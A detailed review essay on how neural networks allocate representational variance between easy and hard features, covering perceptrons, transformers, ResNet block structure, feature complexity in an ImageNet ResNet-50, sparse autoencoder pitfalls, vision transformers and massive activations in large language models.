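The transformer's trouble with complex features is harder to explain by its size, because it had many more parameters than the perceptron. Paren also trained much smaller networks on new strings at every step. A perceptron with about 2,000 parameters learned parities of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with eight. Regularization and the learning rate could still have slowed the transformer down. When Paren repeated some of the experiments with the perceptron's learning rate, the transformer still did better and then worse as the data set grew. The lower learning rate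 in the original experiments was therefore not the only cause of this pattern, but dropout and weight decay remain possible causes.

Paren's results on noise build on *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update an internal memory. The study did not test perceptrons, so it supports Paren's claim about transformers but not his contrast between transformers and perceptrons. Peters, Deng and colleagues trained 300 networks of each kind on each of several features, with settings chosen to suit both, and randomly flipped bits in the training strings. They then tested whether the networks had learned the original feature.

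For majority features, which depend on whether most of three or five chosen bits are on, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 from noisy strings more often than LSTMs did.

But parities, and majorities of an odd number of bits, are unusual in that the original feature is also the best way to predict the label from a noisy string. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, the parity of four noisy bits still matches the original parity 70% of the time, and no other rule does better. A network that minimizes its errors on the noisy data will therefore move towards the original feature.

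For most features this isn't true, and Peters and colleagues found that transformers usually failed on them. They generated 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of a string's ten bits. The transformers predicted labels from noisy strings about as well as possible, but generally learned a different function from the original one. The learned function was usually simpler, meaning it had lower sensitivity. Sensitivity is the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The parity of four bits has a sensitivity of 4, the highest possible, because every flip changes it, while the AND of four bits has a sensitivity of 0.5.

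Transformers may have failed on these functions because the simpler function also gave fewer errors on the noisy data, rather than because they favour simplicity. So Peters and colleagues constructed a case where the original function and a much simpler one did almost equally well. The original was on when exactly three or four of eight chosen bits were on. The transformers moved towards the simpler function, while the LSTMs memorized the training data. Transformers could learn the original when the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, but only if the term had the right strength. This is better evidence of a preference for simplicity, although it comes from one carefully chosen function.

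Earlier research found the same preference without noise in the inputs. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), transformers and LSTMs learned to fit strings with random labels. The functions they learned became more sensitive during training, but the transformers' final functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs', even when both fitted the training data perfectly. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a mathematical explanation. A transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of a long input, but only with isolated weights. Those weights are hard to find by training because a tiny change to them tends to produce a very different, much less sensitive function.

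None of these studies measured variance shares. They show which features a network learns, and how quickly, whereas dominance concerns features that a network has already learned equally well. A transformer that never learns a 22-bit parity will probably give it almost no variance, but we can't infer from this how the transformer would divide its activity between a single bit and a parity it had learned. Transformers take longer to learn complex features, which gives easy ones a longer head start. This may not widen the gap in variance between them, because learning order seemed to matter less in the transformer's decoder than in the perceptron in the experiments that trained one feature at a time.

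Paren's networks would need small changes to settle the question. Both read the whole string and give their answer from a single vector. If each had two outputs, one for a single bit and one for a parity of eight or ten bits, the features' variance shares could be compared directly, without the problem of separate decoder positions. Both networks would need the same regularization and enough training to learn both features perfectly. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether a difference in the gap comes from the architecture or the number of parameters.

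## Image classifiers trained at many widths and depths

The perceptron sweep covered networks with two to eight hidden layers and a fourfold range of widths. Researchers have varied depth and width much further in networks that classify photographs. In the largest of these networks, a single direction can carry most of the variance in a layer, and it seems to reflect a feature as simple as background colour. But nobody controlled which features the photographs contained, and the networks only had to name the object, so these results are harder to interpret than the experiments with bits or artificial images.

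### Long runs of similar layers

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten random seeds for each network. Each dataset has 50,000 small training photographs, sorted into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100.

| Series | Layers | Channels, relative to a standard ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 32, 44, 56, 110, 164 (also 218 and 224 for CIFAR-100) | 1× |
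| Wide networks | 14, 20, 26, 38 | 1×, 2×, 4×, 8×, 10× |

They also trained networks on ImageNet, but used those to compare predictions, not layers.

Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is related to the representational similarity analysis described earlier and scores the similarity of two layers from 0 to 1. In very deep or very wide networks, they found what they call a block structure, a long run of consecutive layers that scored very high with one another. It appeared mostly in the last two of the network's three stages, and wide networks developed it even without residual connections.

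Whether a network develops a block depends on its size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on only part of CIFAR-10, smaller networks developed one too.

Inside the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing this component from the representations made the block almost disappear. In networks without a block, the first component explained only a small fraction of the variance.

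CKA gives large components extra weight, so two layers can have a high score without being nearly identical. Suppose two layers share one component of variance 20, and each also has 20 components of variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. The shared component accounts for only half of each layer's variance, but it raises the score from 0 to 20² / (20² + 20 × 1²), or about 0.95.

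The layers in the block seemed to add little to the classification. A linear classifier's accuracy barely rose from one layer of the block to the next. Deleting groups of layers from the middle stage while keeping the residual connections had little effect on the network's accuracy.

The block appeared with every seed, but two networks that differed only in their seed had very dissimilar representations inside it, even though their representations in other layers were similar.

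### The images behind the first component

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) examines which images produce this component. In networks with a block, most test images produced little activity along the component, while a small group produced orders of magnitude more. In one 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the images in this group all had blue backgrounds, while in another trained with a different seed, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, they had pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

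When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of test images with the most activity along the component, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

They also tested whether the colour itself was responsible, since the blue images might have had something else in common. They replaced each image with a solid block of the colour of its top left pixel. Solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs had, while solid white ones had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern. Training with random changes to the images' colours also weakened the block structure.

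In a 110-layer ResNet, the component began to explain most of the variance after only about 30 training steps. But the images responsible for it kept changing until much later, so the property that dominated at the end may not have been the one that dominated at first.

### Background colour as an easy feature

Background colour can produce the largest component of a representation, even in a network trained to recognize objects. Background colour is easy to compute, like the colour of an object, so this result resembles the dominance of easy features in the controlled experiments.

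This isn't a controlled test, though, because the networks had no output for background colour, so there is no equally well-learned hard feature to compare it with. Background colour is also correlated with class. Photographs of aeroplanes and ships often have blue backgrounds, for example, so a regression on background colour would pick up some of the variance due to class.

The first component's share of the variance is also different from the share explained by a colour. Suppose 2% of images have an activity of 30 along one direction, the rest have none, and all other activity has a total variance of 10. The direction contributes 0.02 × 0.98 × 30² = 17.6, or 64% of the total. If those images are half of the 4% with blue backgrounds, whether the background is blue explains only 31% of the variance. Rare features had low shares in the perceptrons, but this example shows that a large enough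 response can outweigh their rarity.

Simplicity can't explain why the dominant color differs between seeds, because blue and white are about equally easy to detect. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to both the starting weights and the images the network receives during training. This question didn't arise in the perceptron experiments, which used one easy feature and one hard one.

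A network also doesn't need the dominant component to classify well. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The penalty eliminated the block without reducing accuracy, which went from 94.4% to 94.5% for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 75.2% for the 224-layer network on CIFAR-100. Smaller training batches also weakened the block.

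### Why width mattered more here than in the perceptrons

Width had little effect on the gap between easy and hard features in the perceptrons, but in the ResNets it could create a dominant component. These findings are compatible because the perceptron result concerns two chosen features' shares of variance, while the ResNet result concerns the largest component, whatever it represents. A wide perceptron could develop a large component unrelated to either feature, which would lower both shares without changing the ratio between them.

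The range of widths also differed, with the perceptrons' penultimate layers varying fourfold and the ResNets' channels tenfold. With the standard 4,096 examples, the standard perceptron has roughly 15 weights per training example, while a 38-layer ResNet at ten times the standard width has over 1,000 per photograph. The perceptrons may never have been large enough, relative to their data, to develop a block. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 164-layer ResNet of standard width has a block despite having only about 50 weights per photograph, similar to the widest perceptron.

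The inputs probably matter too. Photographs with large areas of one colour can activate the same filter at almost every position, and later layers may amplify this response. Random strings of bits contain no comparable group of extreme inputs. The layers measured also differ, since the block covers many intermediate layers and the perceptron results come only from the penultimate layer. Training ResNets of many widths on the artificial images of colours, textures and shapes, and measuring each feature's share of the variance in every layer, could remove most of these differences.

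### Effective rank

Other researchers have measured how many directions a representation uses, instead of how much variance the largest one takes up. A common measure is effective rank. To calculate it, take a matrix's singular values, which measure its strength along each of its independent directions, and divide them by their sum to get fractions p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is then e^H, where H is the entropy:

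H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

| Fractions along four directions | Entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

All three representations have four directions in the strict sense, but the last one mostly uses one.

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) found in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that deeper networks have lower effective ranks. (They report the entropy itself, so a value of 2 in their plots means about 7.4 directions.) In thousands of untrained networks with 32 units per layer and up to 16 layers, adding layers lowered the effective rank, with or without a nonlinear function. When they trained networks of different depths to zero training error on the same data, the deeper ones still had lower effective ranks.

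In linear networks, the trend held for several optimizers, including an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients. Huh and colleagues also started shallow networks from the lower-rank weights typical of a 32-layer network, but they still tended to end up with higher ranks than deeper networks. But the deepest networks in that experiment didn't fit the data completely, so their rank may be low partly because they hadn't learned some directions.

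One reason for the trend is that differences between directions multiply across layers. If every layer multiplies one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.8, the first is 1.5 times as strong as the second after one layer and about 26 times as strong after eight. Layers with random weights don't all amplify and shrink the same directions, but the gap between the strongest and weakest directions still tends to grow with depth.

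The measure used by Huh and colleagues differs from variance in two ways. They calculated the effective rank from the cosine similarities between images' representations, which ignore how large each representation is, so a few images with enormous activity, like the ones behind the block structure, count no more than any others. The calculation also doesn't subtract the average representation. In rectifier networks, activity is never negative, and different inputs come to share much of it. In a very wide layer with random weights, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0 have a similarity of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. This shared activity lowers the effective rank, but it doesn't vary between inputs, so it can't add to any feature's share of the variance. Linear networks show the trend without this shared activity, so it isn't the only cause.

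### The tunnel effect

Depth also changes what happens within a network. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained perceptrons, ResNets and VGGs (plain convolutional networks) to classify photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer to see which layers contributed most to the classification.

| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Total layers | First layer with 95% of the final accuracy |
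|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 13 | 4 |
| VGG | 19 | 7 |
| ResNet | 34 | 20 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the remaining layers the tunnel. In the perceptron and the VGG, these layers compressed the representation to about as many directions as there were classes. The researchers counted every direction with at least a thousandth of the variance of the largest one. The ResNet's count was higher and rose sharply towards the end of its second-to-last stage.

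In the perceptrons, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so adding layers only made the tunnel longer. Width had a smaller effect. As the number of channels grew from a quarter of the standard to double, the 95% point moved from layer 8 to layer 7 in the 19-layer VGG, and moved earlier and then later again in the 34-layer ResNet. The number of classes mattered more. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet needed 29 layers to reach the 95% point.

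In the VGG, representations of images from the same class moved closer together through the tunnel, while the class averages moved apart. This should reduce the variance share of any feature that varies only within classes, however easy it is. The tunnel also made information about other tasks harder to decode. When Masarczyk and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10 to classify photographs from ten of the CIFAR-100 classes, a linear classifier usually worked best on the last layer before the tunnel.

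Image classifiers therefore do seem to discard information that they no longer need, which makes the larger gaps in deeper perceptrons more surprising.

### Why a low rank doesn't imply an easy feature

Effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions, regardless of what those directions represent. A network with fewer directions has less room for different features, but that doesn't show that the easy ones take up most of the variance. In the worked example from the first section, the easy feature has a variance of 9, the hard one has 1, and four unrelated directions have 2 each, which gives an effective rank of 4.4. The rank would be the same if the easy and hard features swapped variances.

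Rank can also fall while each feature's share stays the same. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a simplified model of a deep classifier in which lower-rank weights pass activity through many layers more efficiently. With ten classes, the effective rank of the outputs fell with depth, and one ten-layer network converged to a rank of two.

A network can distinguish ten classes using only two directions by placing them at equal intervals around a circle, where a straight line can separate each class from the rest. It can also use nine directions and place every class equally far from every other. If the classes are equally common and all images in a class have the same representation, whether an image belongs to a given class explains 11% of the variance in both arrangements. A network can therefore use fewer directions without any class taking up more of the variance than another.

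Counting directions can also miss strong dominance. In the standard perceptron, the easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one. If each feature had its own direction, the method used to study the tunnel would count both, because the hard feature would be far above the threshold of a thousandth.

### Digits paired with cars and trucks

A more direct test is to check which features occupy the leading directions. Yunis (2026) did this in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, using a data set that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each image combines a handwritten MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half alone predicts the label, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

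Yunis trained a four-layer perceptron on these images and examined the leading singular vectors of its first-layer weights, which are the input patterns that the layer amplifies most. The top two were digit detectors. The part of the weights that covers the photograph, the harder half of the image, contained little signal, so the photograph was largely absent from the leading directions. When Yunis swapped the digits but kept the photographs and labels, the network got almost every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs made almost no difference.

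He then trained a series of new networks. After each round of training, he took the top three or so leading directions from every layer's weights and blocked the next network from using them. In later rounds, the weights became more sensitive to the photographs, and swapping cars and trucks eventually caused errors on more than 60% of images. These networks came to depend on the photographs, the harder half of each image, only because the restrictions had damaged the signal from the digits.

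The early networks represented some information about the photographs. A linear classifier trained on the middle layers of five early networks distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for five later ones. Yunis considers this a significant improvement, but the stated uncertainty for the later networks is 3.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference.

As in the earlier experiments where colour and shape predicted the same label, the network did not need to learn the harder half. A test for dominance would have to pair the digits and photographs at random and give each its own output.

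The leading directions of the weights can also differ from those of the activity. Before the nonlinear function, each pattern contributes variance to the layer's activity equal to the square of its singular value times the variance of the input along that pattern. A pattern with a singular value of 3 and an input variance of 1 contributes 9, while one with a singular value of 2 and an input variance of 4 contributes 16. The second pattern ranks lower in the weights but higher in the activity.

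The digits in this data set probably already account for more of the pixel variance than the cars and trucks do, as colour probably did in the images of coloured shapes. The average 0 is a ring and the average 1 is a stroke, whereas the average car and the average truck should look much more alike.

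## Simple and complex features in an ImageNet network

The studies in the previous section mostly examined what the largest directions in an image classifier represent. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, instead collected thousands of features from one network, scored how hard each is to compute, and measured how much the output depends on it. This is the only study that Lampinen and colleagues cite in *Representation biases* for the claim that researchers have found "similar biases in larger models trained on more naturalistic data".

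### Extracting 10,000 features

Fel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data), after which it classified 78.9% of the validation images correctly. ImageNet has no labels for properties like colour or whiskers, so the researchers had to find features in the network's activity.

They used dictionary learning, which looks for a fixed set of directions that can be added together to rebuild any representation:

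φ(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀₀

The directions d are the same for every image. z₁ is the value of the first feature for image x, and so on. Fel and colleagues chose the directions and values that minimized the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the two sides. They allowed no negative numbers, because the network's activity at this point is never negative. The dictionary has ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, about five times as many as the 2,048 channels in the penultimate layer. When they replaced the layer's activity with its reconstruction, over 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same.

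Each z is a function of the image that depends on this particular network, whereas researchers defined the features in the controlled experiments before training any network.

### The complexity score

To score a feature, Fel and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each of n layers, predicting the feature's value z from that layer's activity. The complexity score is one minus the average success of the probes:

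K = 1 − (1/n) × (sum over layers of Var(z) × R²)

Here R² is the fraction of the variation in z that the probe predicts, so it measures decodability, not variance share.

Suppose a network has four layers, and two features each have a variance of 1.

| Feature | R² in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
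| Whiskers | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The last layer represents both equally well for a linear probe. The scores differ only because the sky is readable from the start.

The score can overstate complexity if an early layer contains a feature in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this and think it is most likely early in training.

The variance of z also affects the score. If the sky feature had a variance of 0.5, its complexity would rise from 0.10 to 0.55, even if the probes predicted it just as well. Fel and colleagues expect variances of around 1 or less, because the network keeps its activity at a roughly constant scale. But that scaling applies to whole channels, so a dictionary feature that is rarely active could still have a much smaller variance.

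### Which features are simple, and when they appear

Fel and colleagues couldn't inspect 10,000 features by hand, so they grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30. The simplest features responded to colours (such as those of sky, sea and grass), lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of medium complexity included detectors for low-quality images and for parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people. Ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. The last two are thread-like structures, which other researchers have also found hard for image networks.

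Complex features tended to appear later in training. For each feature of the finished network, Fel and colleagues tested how well a linear probe could decode it from the penultimate layer at every epoch. The resulting measure of lateness had a correlation of about 0.5 with complexity, so either score predicts only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation may be an artifact, because both scores include the variance of z, which makes a feature with a small variance look both complex and late.

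Fel and colleagues also traced how features reach the last layer. Each block of a ResNet has a residual connection and a main branch, which computes what the block adds. They used CKA, the similarity score from the previous section, to compare the activity in both branches with the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features. After the third block, the residual connections already carried nearly all the information about the simplest features, and later blocks changed it little. The most complex features built up gradually through both branches. They found the same trend in a second ResNet-50, using a new dictionary and linear probes instead of CKA.

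This follows partly from the definition, because a feature only counts as simple if probes can read it from most layers. But the definition doesn't determine how the information persists. The experiment suggests that the blocks mostly pass the sky feature on, rather than each computing it again.

### How much the output depends on them

The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activity, so each feature contributes its value multiplied by a fixed weight. Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to the score of the predicted class, whether it raises or lowers that score.

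After the first epoch, the important features ranged from simple to complex. By the end of training, complex features were generally less important, and simple ones had most of the influence. Many of the simple features worked by lowering the score of a class.

Fel and colleagues call the complex features "support features" because each has little influence but together they matter to the network's performance. When the team removed them progressively, starting with the most complex, performance fell noticeably.

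Fel and colleagues point out that a feature's importance depends heavily on how often it occurs. Suppose grass appears in half the images and contributes 1 whenever it does, while whiskers appear in 5% and contribute 4. Grass has an importance of 0.5 and whiskers only 0.2, although whiskers contribute four times as much when they appear.

How often a feature occurs can also make it look complex. For example, probes might read two features equally well, with an average R² of 0.8. Each feature has a value of 2 when present and 0 otherwise, and an output weight of 1.

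| Share of images with the feature | Variance of z | Complexity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.1 |

The rarer feature is measured as complex and unimportant, even though the network computes both features equally early. If the features' values have unequal variances, this effect could produce some of the relationship between complexity and importance.

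Two results suggest that differences in frequency aren't the whole explanation. Such differences should produce the same pattern after the first epoch, but Fel and colleagues didn't find it then. They also found that adding noise to the images changed complex features more than simple ones. If complex features merely had small values, noise should change them less.

### Important features at earlier layers

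Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction at every epoch. The average complexity of all 10,000 features rose quickly and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell over time. They describe this as sedimentation, in which training shortens the computation of the most important features.

The evidence doesn't show that any single feature became simpler. The dictionary was new at each epoch, so the 100 most important features near the end may be different from those near the beginning, and simple features could have replaced complex ones at the top of the ranking. Fel and colleagues add that the important features may just be the common ones. The score is also least reliable early in training, when it may exaggerate complexity, so some of the fall could come from the score becoming more accurate.

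### Importance and variance

None of these results show how much of the variance simple and complex features account for. Importance also depends on the output weights, so a ranking by importance needn't match a ranking by variance. For example, a feature with the same value in every image could be very important but contribute no variance.

The CKA analysis comes closer. In the standard linear form of CKA, the score between a single feature and a layer is:

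CKA = variance share × √(effective number of directions)

The effective number of directions here is the layer's total variance squared, divided by the sum of the squared variances along its principal components. In the worked example from the first section, the variances are 9 for the easy feature, 1 for the hard one and 2 for each of four unrelated directions, so the effective number is 18²/98, or 3.3. The easy feature has a CKA of 0.91 and the hard one 0.10.

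Within one layer, the square root is the same for every feature, so the ratio of two features' CKA scores equals the ratio of their variance shares. Fel and colleagues used the scores to follow information from block to block, but in their discussion they don't compare simple and complex features in the penultimate layer. Comparing them there would test for unequal variance in a realistic network without any new training, but not for dominance in the controlled sense.

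The features aren't independent. Grass and whiskers both depend on which animals people photograph and where, so their variance shares would overlap. The features also don't have their own outputs. The network is trained only to classify the object, and it may need to detect whiskers for a few classes and never need to report the sky. In the perceptrons, by contrast, training rewarded the network equally for computing a bit and a parity correctly.

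### What reconstruction selects

A dictionary trained to rebuild activity is also more likely to include features with high variance, because leaving them out causes larger errors. In the worked example, a dictionary with room for only five directions has the lowest error when it omits the hard feature. It then explains 17/18, or 94%, of the variance but lacks one of the two features that the network outputs.

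Fel and colleagues' dictionary had far more room than that, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that a large dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild activity from a few active features at a time. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each sample, and gave four types of autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size.

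| How common the true features were | Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000-fold differences | TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| Up to 20,000-fold differences | The other three | about 71% | 7–9% |
| All equally common | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| All equally common | The other three | about 67% | almost none |

When features differed in frequency, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. This bias is expected, because a common feature contributes more variance than a rare one of the same strength. The failures with equally common features are a separate problem. They show that a dictionary can rebuild activity fairly well from directions that match none of the true features.

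*Position* (2025) examines whether autoencoders find the same features each time. In its synthetic data, the number of dictionary directions for a group of features was roughly proportional to pᵝ, where p is the group's frequency. If β were 1, a group ten times as common would get ten times as many directions. A large dictionary may therefore contain many variants of common features before it contains one good direction for a rare feature.

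Favoring sparse reconstructions can also hide features that occupy many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealized method that penalizes the total size of the feature values. Suppose the penalty reduces every value by 0.5, stopping at zero. A signal of size 4 along one direction keeps a value of 3.5. A signal with the same total variance spread over 64 directions has a size of 0.5 along each, so it disappears. Hard features may be more vulnerable because a network can spread their computation over several directions.

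These results don't transfer exactly to the dictionary Fel and colleagues built. Fel and colleagues used a different method, without an explicit penalty of this kind, and had about five features per channel, compared with 32 per dimension in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Since over 99% of predictions stayed the same after reconstruction, the dictionary can't have lost much that affects the network's choice of class. The selection is a bigger problem for measuring variance. If complex features usually have small variance shares, the dictionary will tend to include the ones with larger shares, and comparing the features it contains will understate the gap between simple and complex features.

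High variance can also distort importance rankings. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. Each autoencoder reconstructed that direction from a different set of features, and these features dominated the rankings. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When they removed the direction before training the autoencoders, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Repeating the extraction on the ResNet-50 with a different random start would show whether its important features are more stable.

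Another option is to train the dictionary to preserve the network's output instead of its activity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that such dictionaries need fewer features to explain the same amount of a network's performance. This suggests that ordinary dictionaries use many of their features to represent activity that has little effect on the output.

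### The claim about larger models

The 2025 statement by Lampinen and colleagues is fair if "similar biases" means that a large image network tends to learn simple features first and rely on them more, but too strong if it means that simple features take up more of the variance, which is the bias that most of their paper describes. Fel and colleagues report nothing comparable to the perceptron's tenfold gap. The two lines of research aren't fully independent, since Lampinen and Hermann contributed to both.

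A feature that is learned early and passes easily through residual connections doesn't necessarily take up a large share of the variance either. In the controlled experiments, a ResNet-18 learned colour first, but shape still ended up taking up more of the variance.

### Vision transformers

Fel and colleagues studied only ResNet-50s and list vision transformers among the networks that still need testing. Later studies have found a similar order from simple to complex in vision transformers, but did not measure shares of variance.

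Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, examined four vision transformers with the same 12-block design but different training. They automatically labelled units with the word that best fits the images activating them most. Colours were the largest category in the first layer, where one network had 19 units labelled "green". By the last layer, colours had almost vanished, and objects, plants and animals had become dominant. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the same progression in 6,600 features that people annotated.

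The disappearance of colour may be reconciled with the ResNet-50, where simple features survive to the end. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the units of the small perceptron in each block. If those labels describe what the perceptron adds, the residual connections could still carry colour to the last layer without any late block computing it. Each unit also gets only one label, so a unit labelled "elephant" may carry some information about grey.

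In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) looked for features that move between layers during training. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, fitted sparse autoencoders at many combinations of layer and epoch, and tracked the layer where each feature was easiest to detect. Features moved to earlier layers more often than to later ones, mostly early in training. For the groups that moved most, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most 4% of the features in any group moved to later layers.

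Järve and colleagues consider this consistent with Fel and colleagues' results. Their method follows individual features instead of comparing new sets at each epoch, which avoids one weakness of the ResNet study. The movement towards earlier layers is compatible with the rise in average complexity that Fel and colleagues saw if existing features move earlier while the network adds new, more complex ones. The vision transformer did gain more specialized features, with the share that responded mainly to one class rising from 8% at epoch 1 to 33% at epoch 300.

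Järve and colleagues didn't measure how much the output depends on each feature, so they can't confirm that important features in particular move earlier. They also found no clear relationship between a feature's movement and whether it was specific to one class. A proper test of sedimentation would have to follow the same features through training, as they did, while also recording each feature's importance and frequency.

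## What is known about large language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the perceptron experiment on a large language model, a transformer trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token. Repeating it would require comparing the variance shares of an easy and a hard feature that the model has learned equally well and uses in the same way. The studies described below address different questions, though a study of fine-tuning may contain such a comparison under another name.

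### The closest designs

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trains transformers on artificial data built from known factors. This avoids having to identify the factors, which is one of the main difficulties. The study tracks, over the course of training, how many principal components are needed to explain 95% of the variance in the representations. This number shows how many dimensions the network uses, but not which factor takes up the most variance.

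Research on factual relations comes closer to comparing two things that a model has learned equally well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes experiments that used only a linear map to predict the representation of an answer from that of its subject. This worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their CEOs, although the models had learned both relations well. Later work found that linear maps tend to succeed when the subject and the answer often occur together in the training text. So a model can learn two relations well and represent them very differently. But these experiments did not measure variance, and the difference between relations was associated with how common the facts were, not how hard they are to compute.

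A more direct test would be to fine-tune a pretrained model to report both a single bit and a parity of random strings from the same vector. Researchers would also need to measure each feature's share of the variance before fine-tuning, because the single bit may already be easy to read. If fine-tuning changed the hidden activity very little, as in lazy training, the shares would mostly reflect the original model.

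### A few enormous activations

The largest directions of variation in language models often have little to do with the text. Delisle and Tan ran Wikipedia articles through ten models and measured how much of the variance in the middle layers' hidden states, the vectors that represent the tokens, lies along the first principal component. The table shows eight of the ten models. The number in most of the names is the parameter count, in millions (M) or billions (B).

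| Model | Variance along the first component |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

The share has no consistent trend with model size. It rises and then falls slightly within the Pythia family, and the larger Gemma model has the smaller share.

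The cause is a handful of units that take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens. These occur mostly on the first token. When Delisle and Tan left that token out, the first component's share in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, presumably because other tokens also have massive activations.

One token can have this effect because variance depends on squared distance. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the hidden states of the other 999 have a total variance of 1, and the first token's hidden state is 100 units from their average. The first token adds about 0.001 × 100² = 10 to the variance, so the distinction between the first token and the rest explains about 91% of the total variance. At a distance of 1,000 units, it explains about 99.9%.

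Whether a token comes first is about as easy as a feature can be. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how a model detects it. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its hidden state towards a particular direction, which one or two early blocks then amplify enormously. In seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first, so the token's identity hardly matters.

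But the size of the activations depends heavily on normalization, and ease doesn't explain it. In the usual design, each block takes as input a copy of the hidden state rescaled to a fixed length, but adds its output to the original, which can grow without limit. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalization. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

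| Normalization | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on each block's input | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| On each block's input and output | 520 | 9.8 |
| A squashing function applied to each unit instead | 153 | 10.0 |
| On each block's output, and on the queries and keys used in attention | 92 | 10.0 |

All four models predict text about equally well. The reported figures are for the size of the largest activation rather than the variance, but shrinking that activation from 3,818 to 92 would reduce its variance by a factor of about 1,700. If the first token accounted for 97% of the variance before and the rest of the activity stayed the same, it would account for about 2% afterwards. Training settings also affect the largest activation. Without weight decay, it rose to 12,275 and perplexity got slightly worse.

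Massive activations are best understood as a by-product of the architecture, because changing the normalization removes most of the variance advantage of the feature behind them without making that feature any harder. They still resemble the perceptron result, since the feature is easy, is learned early and takes up most of the variance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that massive activations emerge after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps in two Pythia models.

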